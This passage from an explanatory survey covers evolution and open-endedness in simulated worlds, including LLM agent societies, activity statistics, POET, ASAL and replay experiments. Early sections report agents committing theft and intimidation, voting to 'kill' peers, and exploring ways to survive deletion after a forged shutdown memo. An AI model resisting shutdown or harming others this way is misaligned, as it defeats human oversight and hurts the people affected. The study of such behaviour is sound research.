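Behaviour can also spread without births. Claude agents committed no crimes in a Claude-only world but used intimidation and theft in the mixed one. The company suggests that they picked up these habits from other agents. They may equally have been responding to being robbed. One test would be to show Claude agents thefts that never affect them. If they still began to steal, imitation would be the better explanation.

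### Shared language in the second study

In September 2026, the company released results from a second study, Emergence World 2. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) counts seven worlds. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* and Inc. Russia count eight, of which seven each used a single model and one mixed them. Each world had ten agents, and most ran for 16 days. The Grok world again died out on the fourth day, although it used a newer version of the model.

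In this study, the agents' vocabulary came closest to evolving. In one world, an agent began repeating the phrase "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Other agents adopted it, and La Nación reports almost 5,000 uses. In the Claude world, "name-first" came to mean taking responsibility for a claim, and agents used it 1,065 times. At the peak, nearly 55% of messages in the Gemini world were unintelligible to the researchers, while the figure for Qwen and Mistral almost always stayed below 5%.

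Phrases like these vary, pass from agent to agent and spread unequally, so they could meet all three conditions. Counting how many new agents took up each phrase after hearing it would be more informative than counting its uses, because one agent can repeat a phrase a thousand times. Even if agents copied phrases at random, a few would become common through drift. To show selection, researchers would have to find that phrases with a particular quality, such as brevity, regularly spread faster than others.

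### Recalled or evolved

Claims of evolution among LLM agents are harder to test because language models are trained on a great deal of text about societies, games and survival. A Kempner agent starts with no knowledge, so any skill in later generations has to come from mutation and selection. If an LLM agent shares food in a famine, the log of the run would look the same whether it does so because its ancestors left more offspring by sharing or because people share food in the stories on which the model was trained.

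The earliest events in TerraLingua show how much of the agents' behaviour was there from the start. By step 2 of one run, an agent had written a list of collaboration projects. By step 3 of a core run, two agents were taking energy from each other, and one of them called it self-defence. By step 4 of one run, an agent had posted a notice claiming territory. Selection cannot have produced these behaviours in four steps, and could only make them more or less common later. The researchers link the rarity of aggression to developers training models to be cooperative.

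Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested survival behaviour more directly in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They used a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Their LLM agents used energy, died when it ran out, and could share, attack or reproduce. Under extreme scarcity, agents on the strongest models attacked others more than 80% of the time. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from behind a deadly poison zone, compliance fell from 100% to 33%.

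This world had births and deaths, so its agents could in principle have evolved a drive to survive. Masumori and Ikegami instead attribute the behaviour to habits the models acquired in training. That seems right, because agents that refuse to cross a poison zone on the first attempt have not had generations in which to evolve that refusal.

The second Emergence study has a similar problem. On the tenth day, the agents received a forged memo claiming that humans were preparing a law to shut down their world. Inc. Russia reports that none of the worlds' agents checked the memo before acting, and Barkley describes agents exploring ways to survive deletion. Machines that resist being switched off are common in science fiction, and the memo put the agents in the same situation.

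### Controls that could separate the two

One control is to keep the rules the same but change the words. "Energy" could become "counter A", "death" could become "the session closes", and "offspring" could become "a new row". If attacks fell from 80% to 20%, the original words would have been responsible for most of them. If attacks stayed at 80%, the agents might have worked out from the rules that attacking helps them, or recognised a familiar game despite the new names. Renaming can therefore expose some recalled behaviour, but it cannot show that the rest evolved. The researchers did roughly the reverse in OpenLife when they gave the agents a new prompt with a more suggestive description of themselves, and the agents' behaviour changed.

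A stricter version changes the rules so that the familiar strategy loses. For example, food could spoil whenever one agent hands it to another. Agents that share out of habit would keep sharing, while agents that reason well would stop almost at once. If selection is acting, sharing should decline over generations because the agents most inclined to share leave fewer offspring.

Researchers can also swap the language model and keep everything else the same, as Emergence AI did. The number of crimes ranged from 0 to 683 under identical rules and without reproduction, which suggests that much of the difference came from the models, though one reported run per model is weak evidence. The swap would be more informative if the agents reproduced. If populations running on two different models behaved very differently at first but became similar over many generations, the models' training would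 be a poor explanation for the change.

The most direct control removes inheritance and keeps everything else. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, new agents would write their strategies without seeing the survivors' strategies. TerraLingua's version without personalities comes close, but it also removes the differences between agents. A cleaner control would give each newborn fresh random traits. Suppose the share of agents that give away food rises from 60% to 80% over twenty generations in the normal world, and from 60% to 75% with fresh traits. Inherited traits would then account for only about 5 of the 20 points. The other 15 might come from advice accumulated in artifacts.

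For artifacts, the matching control is the inert version, in which agents see no artifacts. But these agents also have less to read at each step, which the researchers think is why their populations lasted longest. Showing agents artifacts of the same length from an unrelated run would keep the amount of reading the same while removing the link to their own predecessors.

Biologists also test for inherited change by raising organisms from different populations in the same surroundings. In TerraLingua, researchers could start a new world with no artifacts, giving half the agents the personalities of the founders of a long run and the other half those of its last agents. If agents with the later personalities regularly left more offspring, the population had evolved to suit that world. If neither group had a consistent advantage, whatever the society had gained was probably in its artifacts.

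## Open-endedness and how it is measured

Open-endedness is the continued production of new kinds of thing, without settling into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. A large output is not enough to show it. TerraLingua's agents wrote thousands of texts in a single run, but that number doesn't show whether new kinds of text kept appearing. Life on Earth seems to be open-ended, but simulations mostly stop being so. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

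*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out that researchers have not fully agreed on a definition of open-endedness. Some look for new kinds of organisms and interactions, while others look for improvements in the ability to evolve, or for major transitions such as solitary organisms forming colonies.

A long running time and diversity are both easy to mistake for open-endedness. Tierra's hosts and parasites could rise and fall in cycles indefinitely without producing anything new. Diversity is the number of types present at one time, and a population can stay diverse without changing, as a thousand different programs would if they all copied themselves perfectly and at equal rates.

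Rising complexity is the closest of the three to open-endedness, but it can also occur alone. If every program is one instruction longer than its parent, length increases forever in a completely predictable way. Something new can also be simpler than what came before, as when Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor gave rise to a 45-instruction parasite. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity and adaptation are only loosely connected, and recommends measuring them separately.

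### Novel but learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives the most exact general definition of open-endedness. In it, an observer watches a system produce a series of outputs and tries to predict the later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

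- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a harder output to come. Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier outputs always makes a given later one easier to predict. Part of a table of errors for an open-ended system might look like this:

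| Outputs seen so far | Error for output 5 | Error for output 6 | Error for output 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Errors increase along each row because of novelty, and decrease down each column because of learnability.

White noise fails the test. If a screen shows a random digit every second, with all ten equally likely, the observer can learn the probabilities, but the thousandth digit is no harder to predict than the tenth, so errors don't increase along the rows. If somebody instead keeps switching the screen to an unrelated channel, each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels don't help predict later ones, so the system isn't learnable.

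A system that cycles is also not open-ended. If a light turns red, green and blue in a fixed order, an observer who has seen a few rounds can predict every later colour. The light could seem open-ended only to someone who forgets the earlier colours or stops watching before the cycle repeats.

A program that keeps improving at one game can count as open-ended, at least for a time. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as an example, treating its successive versions as the outputs. AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Expert players found its moves surprising and improved by studying them, yet later versions still beat them. For an average player, such a program eventually stops being learnable because its style becomes too strange. An observer who already knew perfect play, and judged each version by its results against that play, would never find anything novel.

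No program of fixed size can stay novel forever, because its memory allows only a finite number of versions. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

Later versions of AlphaGo differ from earlier ones mainly in their weights, so they are tuned copies by the structural definition. A system can therefore be open-ended for an observer without producing new types, which makes Hughes and colleagues' definition broader than the one biologists and artificial-life researchers usually have in mind.

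### Counting evolutionary activity

Tests for evolving populations are older and don't need an observer who makes predictions. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which are based on how long the components of a population last. The researcher chooses what to count as a component, such as genes, whole genomes or species. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives each component a counter that goes up by one for every time step the component exists. Selection tends to remove harmful components, so a high count is some evidence that a component is useful.

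A component can also last by luck. To account for this, researchers run a neutral control, known as a shadow, alongside the real simulation. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the real run, one is born or dies in the control, but the computer randomly chooses which organism reproduces or dies. The control therefore has the same amount of reproduction, death and mutation, but no selection.

In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon recommends resetting the control to match the real population after each snapshot, which is a record of the components that exist at that point. Otherwise the two populations drift apart and comparing them becomes meaningless. A component's normalised activity is the number of snapshots in which the real run contained it, minus the number in which the control contained it.

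Suppose a researcher has taken ten snapshots, and the last one contains three genes:

| Gene | Snapshots present, real run | Snapshots present, control | Normalised activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The total activity is 10 + 5 + 4 = 19, and the normalised total is 7. A gene that has died out adds nothing to either total. Gene B has a negative score because mutation keeps recreating it and selection keeps removing it, while the control has no selection.

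The lowest score also gives a rough idea of how far chance can move a count. Channon treats a component as adaptive only if its score is greater than the absolute value of the most negative score, which is 2 in this example. If gene C has just risen from 2 to 3, it is newly adaptive. New activity is the sum of the scores of newly adaptive components divided by the number of components present, here 3/3 = 1.

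None of these statistics is enough on its own. Ten genes that never die out add ten to the total at every step, even if nothing new appears. A population that replaces each useful gene with another has plenty of new activity but accumulates nothing. Channon therefore requires the normalised total and the median to keep growing, and new activity to remain positive.

### Which systems pass

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied an early version of the statistics to two simulations and to the fossil record. Activity trended strongly upward in the fossil record but not in the simulations. The 1998 study obtained a similar result for Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. The fossil record has no control run, but Bedau and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because a badly adapted family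 of organisms would probably die out before leaving fossils.

A simulation's result can depend on its settings. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish varied the mutation rate in a model of competing species. At low rates, the surviving species built up activity but few new ones appeared, while at high rates species replaced one another too quickly to build up activity. New species kept establishing themselves only at intermediate rates, and even then their number did not keep growing as it has in the fossil record.

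Channon describes experiments in which Stout and Spector tried to get populations that were not open-ended to pass the normalised test. Some populations changed only by drift, some had a fixed score, and some had a score that changed at regular intervals. None passed, which is good evidence that change alone is not enough to pass the test.

According to Channon, Geb is the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the normalised test. Geb is his own system, a world of agents with evolved neural networks, so a pass by someone else's system would be more convincing. It is also hard to see what Geb's agents are doing after the early stages, so the evidence is mostly the statistics themselves.

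Geb also shows that a system can pass a test of open-endedness and still grow in complexity far too slowly to produce anything like an animal, even if that growth has no limit. The complexity of its most complex agent grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and brain size. Channon calculates that a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, and far larger brains, would produce an agent with about 53 active genes. The same formula gives about 16 for a world with room for 6,400 agents. Humans, mice and a millimetre-long worm each have around 20,000 protein-coding genes.

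### The four MODES measures

A neutral control takes work to build because it has to match one particular simulation. *The MODES Toolbox*, by Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, offers a more general method that uses a record of who descended from whom. The method ignores any lineage that dies out within a set number of generations and takes four measurements of the rest.

Suppose the lasting types were P and Q at one check, and Q, R and S at the next, and that R had also existed long before. The measures that *The MODES Toolbox* proposes would work roughly as follows:

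| Measure | What it tracks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Types that were absent at the previous check | 2 (R and S) |
| Novelty | Types that have never appeared before | 1 (S) |
| Complexity | The amount of useful information in the most complex type | Depends on the genomes |
| Ecology | How many types coexist, and how evenly | 1.58 bits if all three are equally common |

Comparing change with novelty helps to detect cycles. A population that alternates between the same two types shows change at every check, but its novelty soon falls to zero.

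Channon objects that lasting a long time does not prove usefulness. This is a strong objection, because some lineage always survives, even if the computer chooses every parent at random. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution* adds that some of the metrics make sense only in Avida. That seems too harsh for the toolbox as a whole, since *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have applied it to a range of systems, including ecologies. Defining useful information for other kinds of organism may take some effort.

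### ToLSim

A recent test shows how much the control run can affect the result. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, March 2026) applied Channon's procedure to the Tree of Life Simulation (ToLSim), which Sinapayen wrote. Its agents move around a grid of 50 × 50 cells, eat one another and clone themselves. Each has heritable properties such as speed, maximum energy and the age at which it can reproduce. De Pinho and Sinapayen counted each value of a property as a gene, so a speed of 3 was one gene and a speed of 4 another.

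They ran the simulation 20 times, for 2 million steps each:

| Statistic | Result in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Total activity | Unbounded in 8, bounded in 4, unclear in 8 |
| Normalised total and median activity | Bounded in all 20 |
| New activity | Zero most of the time in all 20 |

The eight favourable runs are weak evidence of open-endedness, since total activity can rise when old genes persist. When De Pinho and Sinapayen subtracted the control, the totals fell below zero, meaning that the genes present had on balance been more common under random choice. They suggest that random choice preserves more variety than selection does, and conclude that ToLSim does not appear to be open-ended, at least at the level of genes.

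The agents' properties have no upper limit, so in theory there are infinitely many genes to discover, but few are likely to help. An agent on a grid 50 cells wide probably gains nothing from a speed of 500. The count also left out the agents' sensors, which determine whom they can eat and are a likely place for predator-prey competition to produce something new. De Pinho and Sinapayen acknowledge that ToLSim might pass if they counted individuals or species instead. They judged by eye whether each curve was still rising, so it is unsurprising that eight cases were unclear.

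### The choice of component

The same run can pass or fail a test of open-endedness depending on what the researcher counts. If organisms have ten genes, each with two versions, there are only 20 gene versions to discover but 2^10, or 1,024, possible genomes. A researcher counting gene versions might see novelty end almost immediately, while one counting genomes could record new ones for hundreds of generations. Neither would be wrong, and Bedau and colleagues accept that a system may belong in different classes at different levels.

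Components that nobody thought of in advance are harder to deal with. A count of the programs in Tierra that copy themselves unaided would have missed the parasites. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* argues more generally that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) accepts this argument and focuses on mechanisms that promote novelty instead of trying to measure open-endedness.

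Hughes and colleagues disagree. Their observer learns, so the model used for measurement can change along with the system. Once the observer and the error measure are fixed, an experiment can test for open-endedness, for example by asking people to predict a system's next output. This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to choose the error measure in advance. An observer who scores only the length of Tierra's programs could not tell a parasite from any other program of the same length.

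### POET and its successors

Simulations often stop producing new things because the organisms have solved the problem their world poses. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to avoid this by evolving the problems too. It pairs each obstacle course with a simulated walker that is learning to cross it. Periodically, POET makes slightly altered copies of the courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better on it.

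These transfers were the most important part of the design. A walker may learn a way of moving on one course that another course requires. Hughes and colleagues write that POET's agents eventually solved environments that agents trained directly on them could not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also archives variants that may become useful later, but its benchmark stays the same.

POET meets both conditions for a while. Mutation produces courses that an observer hasn't seen, and because each mutation is small, the observer can roughly predict a course from its ancestors. But courses are built from a limited list of features, so once a walker can cross every possible course, POET can't produce a harder one.

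Later systems expanded the range of problems. Enhanced POET (2020) used small neural networks to generate more varied terrain. AdA trained mostly on the task variants it could learn the most from. OMNI-EPIC (2024) has a language model write new environments as code, so they are not limited to a fixed list of features, and uses a model's estimate of what people find interesting to choose which to pursue. The designs still depend on what the language model can generate and what it rates as interesting.

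### ASAL and its successors

Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL) searches for whole simulated worlds. Researchers from Sakana AI, MIT, OpenAI and elsewhere introduced it in December 2024. ASAL runs a simulation, takes pictures of it at intervals, and compares them using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The model used here turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists.

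ASAL can search for a world that matches a written description, or for a set of worlds that look as different as possible from one another. It can also search for open-endedness by comparing each picture of a world with the most similar earlier picture from the same run. If the average similarity is 0.95 in one world and 0.70 in another, ASAL ranks the second higher because that world keeps reaching states that look unlike its earlier ones. Some of the cellular automata it found (worlds made of cells that follow simple local rules) scored higher than the Game of Life.

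This is a fairly weak test of open-endedness. The foundation model doesn't learn during the run, so the score measures novelty but not whether the past helps to predict the future. The score also covers a limited number of pictures and misses any change that doesn't affect how the world looks, so it might not detect a parasite like Tierra's.

ASAL++, a 2025 extension, uses another model to review a simulation's history and propose a new target for it to evolve towards. In other methods, the search determines its own direction. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes* uses curiosity-driven search to find worlds with varied ecosystems. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia* ranks patterns partly by how much their behaviour differs from the rest of the population's. These methods reduce the need for a person to specify what to look for, but a person still chooses the model or measure of difference used to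 judge what counts as new.

### What novelty does to forecasts

If a system's outputs stay novel to an observer, the observer seemingly cannot forecast them in detail. In the notation of Hughes and colleagues, a perfect forecast made at time t would have ℓ(t, T) = 0 for every later output. No output could then be harder to predict than another, so the system would not be novel. An observer therefore cannot make a perfect long-range forecast of a system that is open-ended for them.

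This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the definition requires errors to keep increasing but not to become large. Errors of 0.1, 0.11, 0.111 and so on increase forever without reaching 0.12, and a forecaster might find them acceptable. To show that detailed forecasts will fail badly, one also has to show that the errors grow large enough to matter. The argument is also close to circular, because the definition already includes unpredictability. Determining whether a particular process is open-ended, and for how long, still requires evidence.

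Several kinds of forecast are still possible in an open-ended system. Learnability implies that forecasts of a given output improve as that output gets closer, so someone who updates their forecast after every generation should do better than someone who forecasts once. Small mutations also make forecasting easier, because offspring mostly resemble their parents.

Forecasts can also succeed by leaving out detail, so whether a system is predictable can depend on which errors the observer chooses to count. In Tierra, when programs received equal slices of processor time, a forecaster could have expected them to become shorter without foreseeing how parasites would work. Someone might also extrapolate the benchmark scores of self-modifying agents without being able to name the next tool they will add.

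The rules of a simulation also exclude some outcomes. Free-living programs in Avida will not turn into parasites, and a Kempner population cannot grow beyond what its fixed stock of biomass supports. These forecasts hold whatever evolves under the rules, but they depend on the rules staying in force, so fewer such forecasts are reliable in a system that can rewrite its own rules.

One observer may be able to forecast what another cannot. For example, someone with an exact copy of a simulation, including its random numbers, can find out what will happen by running the copy first. This may take as long as the original run, and it isn't possible for a process that exists only once.

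Hughes and colleagues note that even if an AI system continues to improve, it stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand what it produces, because its outputs are no longer learnable for them. They also consider this a safety problem, because people who cannot understand a system's outputs cannot oversee it well.

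## Whether repeated runs take the same path

One run of a simulation shows only one of the paths that a population could have taken, and that path may have been an accident. To find out how likely it was, researchers have to do a replay experiment, which restarts evolution many times from the same state or from a known earlier one. Replay experiments measure both contingency and convergence. An outcome is contingent if it depends on chance events or on the particular history before it, and separate lineages converge when they arrive at similar traits.

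### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The question of whether repeated runs take the same path comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to an early point, such as the Cambrian explosion about 540 million years ago, and letting it play again. He expected the living world to turn out very differently, and thought nobody could ever do the experiment.

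Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, disagreed. He thought evolution can take many routes but its "destinations are limited" (quoted in National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*). Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on how precisely one compares outcomes. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, 2018) reviews laboratory replays and finds that repeatable outcomes are common if one defines them broadly, for example by which genes change rather than which exact mutations occur. Convergence in nature is also more common than many biologists expected. But the more two lineages already differ, the less reliably selection brings them to the same result.

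Contingency also has two meanings, which *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) takes from the philosopher John Beatty. In the first, the starting state does not settle the outcome, so identical populations in identical conditions can end up different. In the second, the outcome requires a particular earlier state. Tierra's hyperparasites were contingent in this sense because they depended on parasites. An outcome is contingent in both senses if it requires a certain history but may not appear even after that history.

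### Fifty populations in Avida

In the best-known digital replay, reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started 50 Avida populations from the same program, which could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Conditions were identical except for the random numbers. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by a factor that rose from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU, the hardest.

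By the end, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. In each, the researchers traced the lineage that evolved EQU back to the ancestor and counted a step whenever an offspring's code differed from its parent's. The shortest route to EQU took 51 steps and the longest 721, though in principle 16 mutations would have been enough.

The solutions also differed between runs. The first programs to perform EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions, and the minimum number needed for EQU ranged from 17 to 43. These programs' parents could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, but no simpler function was common to all of them.

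One lineage shows how much could depend on one chance mutation. It reached EQU in 111 steps, of which 45 improved fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. At step 110, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs had that damaged code, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, that program could no longer perform it. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

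Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward. They tried all 36 ways of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each, and also an environment that rewarded only EQU:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
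| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments, so no single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance. The zero in the last row is much harder to explain by chance, especially since those populations tested more programs on average than those in the first row (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the code from which EQU evolved in other populations.

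Lenski told O'Neill that complex features can arise "via many pathways" as long as the environment favours some of the forms in between. That fits Conway Morris's view that many routes lead to one destination, but more than half of the populations had not evolved EQU when the experiment stopped. Some might have done so later, so the 46% applies only to runs of this length.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

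Runs that miss an outcome may have had bad luck or an unpromising starting point, and counting the runs that reach it does not show which. In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues devised a way to separate these explanations, using the bacterium *E. coli*. As Bundy and colleagues describe the experiment, twelve populations from one ancestor first evolved for 2,000 generations on glucose. The researchers then started three new populations from each one and let them evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

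The method divides the result into three parts. Adaptation is the change in the average over all the populations. Chance is the variation among populations with the same founder, and history is the variation among groups with different founders. In a small invented example, three founders each start three populations in a new environment:

| Founder | Fitness at the start | Final fitness of its three populations | Average |
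|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 | 5.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 5.1, 5.4, 5.7 | 5.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 5.4, 5.6, 5.8 | 5.6 |

Average fitness rises from 2.0 to 5.4, so adaptation contributes 3.4. The variance within a row averages 0.057, so the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.24.

The variance among the three row averages is 0.04, but this overstates the effect of history. Each average is based on only three populations, so luck alone would produce a variance of 0.057/3, or 0.019, among them. Subtracting this leaves 0.021, a standard deviation of about 0.15. The founders' fitness had a standard deviation of 1 at the start, so evolution in the new environment has erased most of the effect of history.

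Similarly, a thousand generations on maltose largely erased the fitness differences that Travisano's bacteria had built up on glucose. In most later experiments with other microbes and with digital organisms, adaptation dominated in traits under strong selection, while chance and history mattered more in traits that selection barely affected. The same runs can therefore converge in one trait and diverge in another.

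### How deep the footprint of history goes

Travisano and colleagues suspected that a much longer history might have effects that selection could not erase. Testing this in bacteria would take years, but digital organisms evolve faster. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami moved adapted digital populations into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, though their history still affected their fitness. History mattered more when the new environment resembled the old one, and adaptation mattered more when it did not.

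Bundy and colleagues also varied the length of the history. They evolved ten Avida populations from one ancestor in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The populations ran for 500,000 updates, Avida's unit of time, or about 66,000 generations. The researchers took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, which gave them 30 founders with shallow, intermediate or deep histories.

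Each founder then started ten populations in each of two new environments, and all 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. The "overlapping" environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the "orthogonal" environment rewarded only the new ones.

In the overlapping environment, adaptation affected fitness several times as much as history did when the history was shallow. When the history was deep, it mattered as much as adaptation or slightly more. In the orthogonal environment, the effect of history also grew with depth, but the effect of adaptation exceeded that of even the deepest history within a few thousand updates. For each of the ten original populations, a deep history reduced later adaptation more in the overlapping environment than in the orthogonal one. If the two environments had been equivalent, the chance that all ten populations would differ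 in the same direction would have been 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%.

Bundy and colleagues describe this as history constraining adaptation. In their explanation, a population with a deep history had already evolved many of the 38 old functions and kept that advantage in the overlapping environment. It therefore had less left to gain, which doesn't mean it was stuck. Populations had also gained different amounts before the move, so the differences among them persisted.

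Unlike fitness, genome length depended mostly on history and chance in both environments, and adaptation contributed almost nothing. Anyone who knew only the new environment could have predicted that fitness would rise, but not whether the programs would get longer or shorter.

Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both older and more recent history affected the fitness of bacteria, but only recent history had a predictable effect.

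### Replaying the citrate bacteria

Since 1988, Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, freezing samples every 500 generations, according to National Geographic. The researchers can revive the frozen bacteria and restart a population from an earlier point in its history, much like rewinding Gould's tape.

The bacteria live in a broth containing citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it. Either a single very rare mutation had occurred, or earlier mutations had first made the ability possible. Restarting the population from different generations can help distinguish these explanations. If one rare mutation was enough, restarts from any generation should have about the same small chance of success. If earlier mutations were necessary, only restarts from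 later generations should succeed.

Grant reports in *Evolution loves history* that bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved citrate use again, but some from later generations did. This supports the second explanation. The ability was contingent in both of Beatty's senses, because it required a certain history and did not always follow from it.

The Avida and citrate results are consistent with each other. EQU could build on many different combinations of simpler functions, all of which earned rewards, so nearly half the populations evolved it. Citrate use apparently depended on a more specific set of earlier changes, and only one population in twelve acquired it.

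Replays can also narrow down when an outcome became likely. Ferguson (2024) examined digital organisms that evolved the ability to learn, and found that a single mutation could change learning from a rare outcome to a nearly certain one. Every lineage in the study had such "potentiating" mutations. The correct forecast can therefore change greatly within a few generations, even though the organisms have not yet changed in any way an observer would notice.

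### Programs rewritten by a language model

In all of these experiments, mutations were random. If a language model proposes the changes instead, separate runs might become more alike, because the same model tends to propose similar changes in each. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the first evidence on this. It uses Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share 8,000 memory cells and try to make one another crash. For instance, a warrior can write an instruction into its opponent's path that stops any process that runs it.

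Each run started from a different warrior written by a person. In every round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrote warriors to find one that did well against the winners of earlier rounds, and the best one joined the list of opponents. A score determined which warriors were selected, but it depended on opponents that kept changing. The method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

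Warriors earn points for as long as they keep running. A battle between two warriors has two points, which are given out at a constant rate and split equally among those still running. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

Evolving warriors against a single fixed opponent produced specialists. In an earlier test against 294 human-written warriors, the evolved warriors together beat or tied 96.3% of them, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. Warriors evolved over successive rounds against a growing list of opponents became better against human-written warriors they had never met.

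Kumar and colleagues made 96 independent runs and compared the warriors' behaviour and code. They measured a warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors. To compare code, they used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers much as ASAL's model does with pictures. Over the rounds, behaviour became more alike across runs, but code did not. The researchers compare this to animals that evolved eyes or wings separately, through different genetic mechanisms.

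The convergence in behaviour was weak. It did not appear in every run and was visible only in statistics across many runs. Full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds, according to the trend that Kumar and colleagues fitted.

Some of the convergence may also be a side effect of general improvement. Suppose each warrior's wins were spread at random over the opponents. Two warriors that each beat 60% of them would have different results against 48% of the opponents, while two that each beat 85% would differ on only about 26%. Skilled warriors would therefore look more alike even if they had nothing else in common. Comparing warriors from different runs that have equal overall success would show how much convergence remains after accounting for this effect.

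The shared language model is a larger problem. Bundy and colleagues mention the philosopher Russell Powell's distinction between parallelism, where lineages become similar because they inherited the same underlying machinery, and convergence, where selection from outside makes them similar. All 96 runs used the same model, instructions and example programs, so their warriors could have become similar in either way. The lasting variety in the code is some evidence that the model didn't just keep writing the same program. But an embedding also depends on names and comments, so two warriors that work the same way might still have different embeddings.

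Repeating the experiment with several unrelated models, and with random mutation, would help explain why warriors come to behave alike. Kumar and colleagues say random mutation is possible but much less efficient. If warriors still came to behave alike in these runs, selection would be the better explanation.

The design of the contest also affected the path within each run. When warriors faced only the previous winner, they produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Facing up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%. It also made the contest change less from round to round, since one new opponent among ten matters less than one among two. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why behaviour settled within a run, but it does not explain why separate runs became more alike.

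### How many runs are enough

If an outcome has a chance p of appearing in each run, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For this probability to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). If p is 5%, n is 58.4, so a researcher needs 59 runs.

| Chance of the outcome per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
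| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare outcomes, the number of runs needed to see the outcome once is close to 3 divided by p. Estimating its probability takes more runs, roughly 200 to estimate a 5% chance to within about three percentage points either way.

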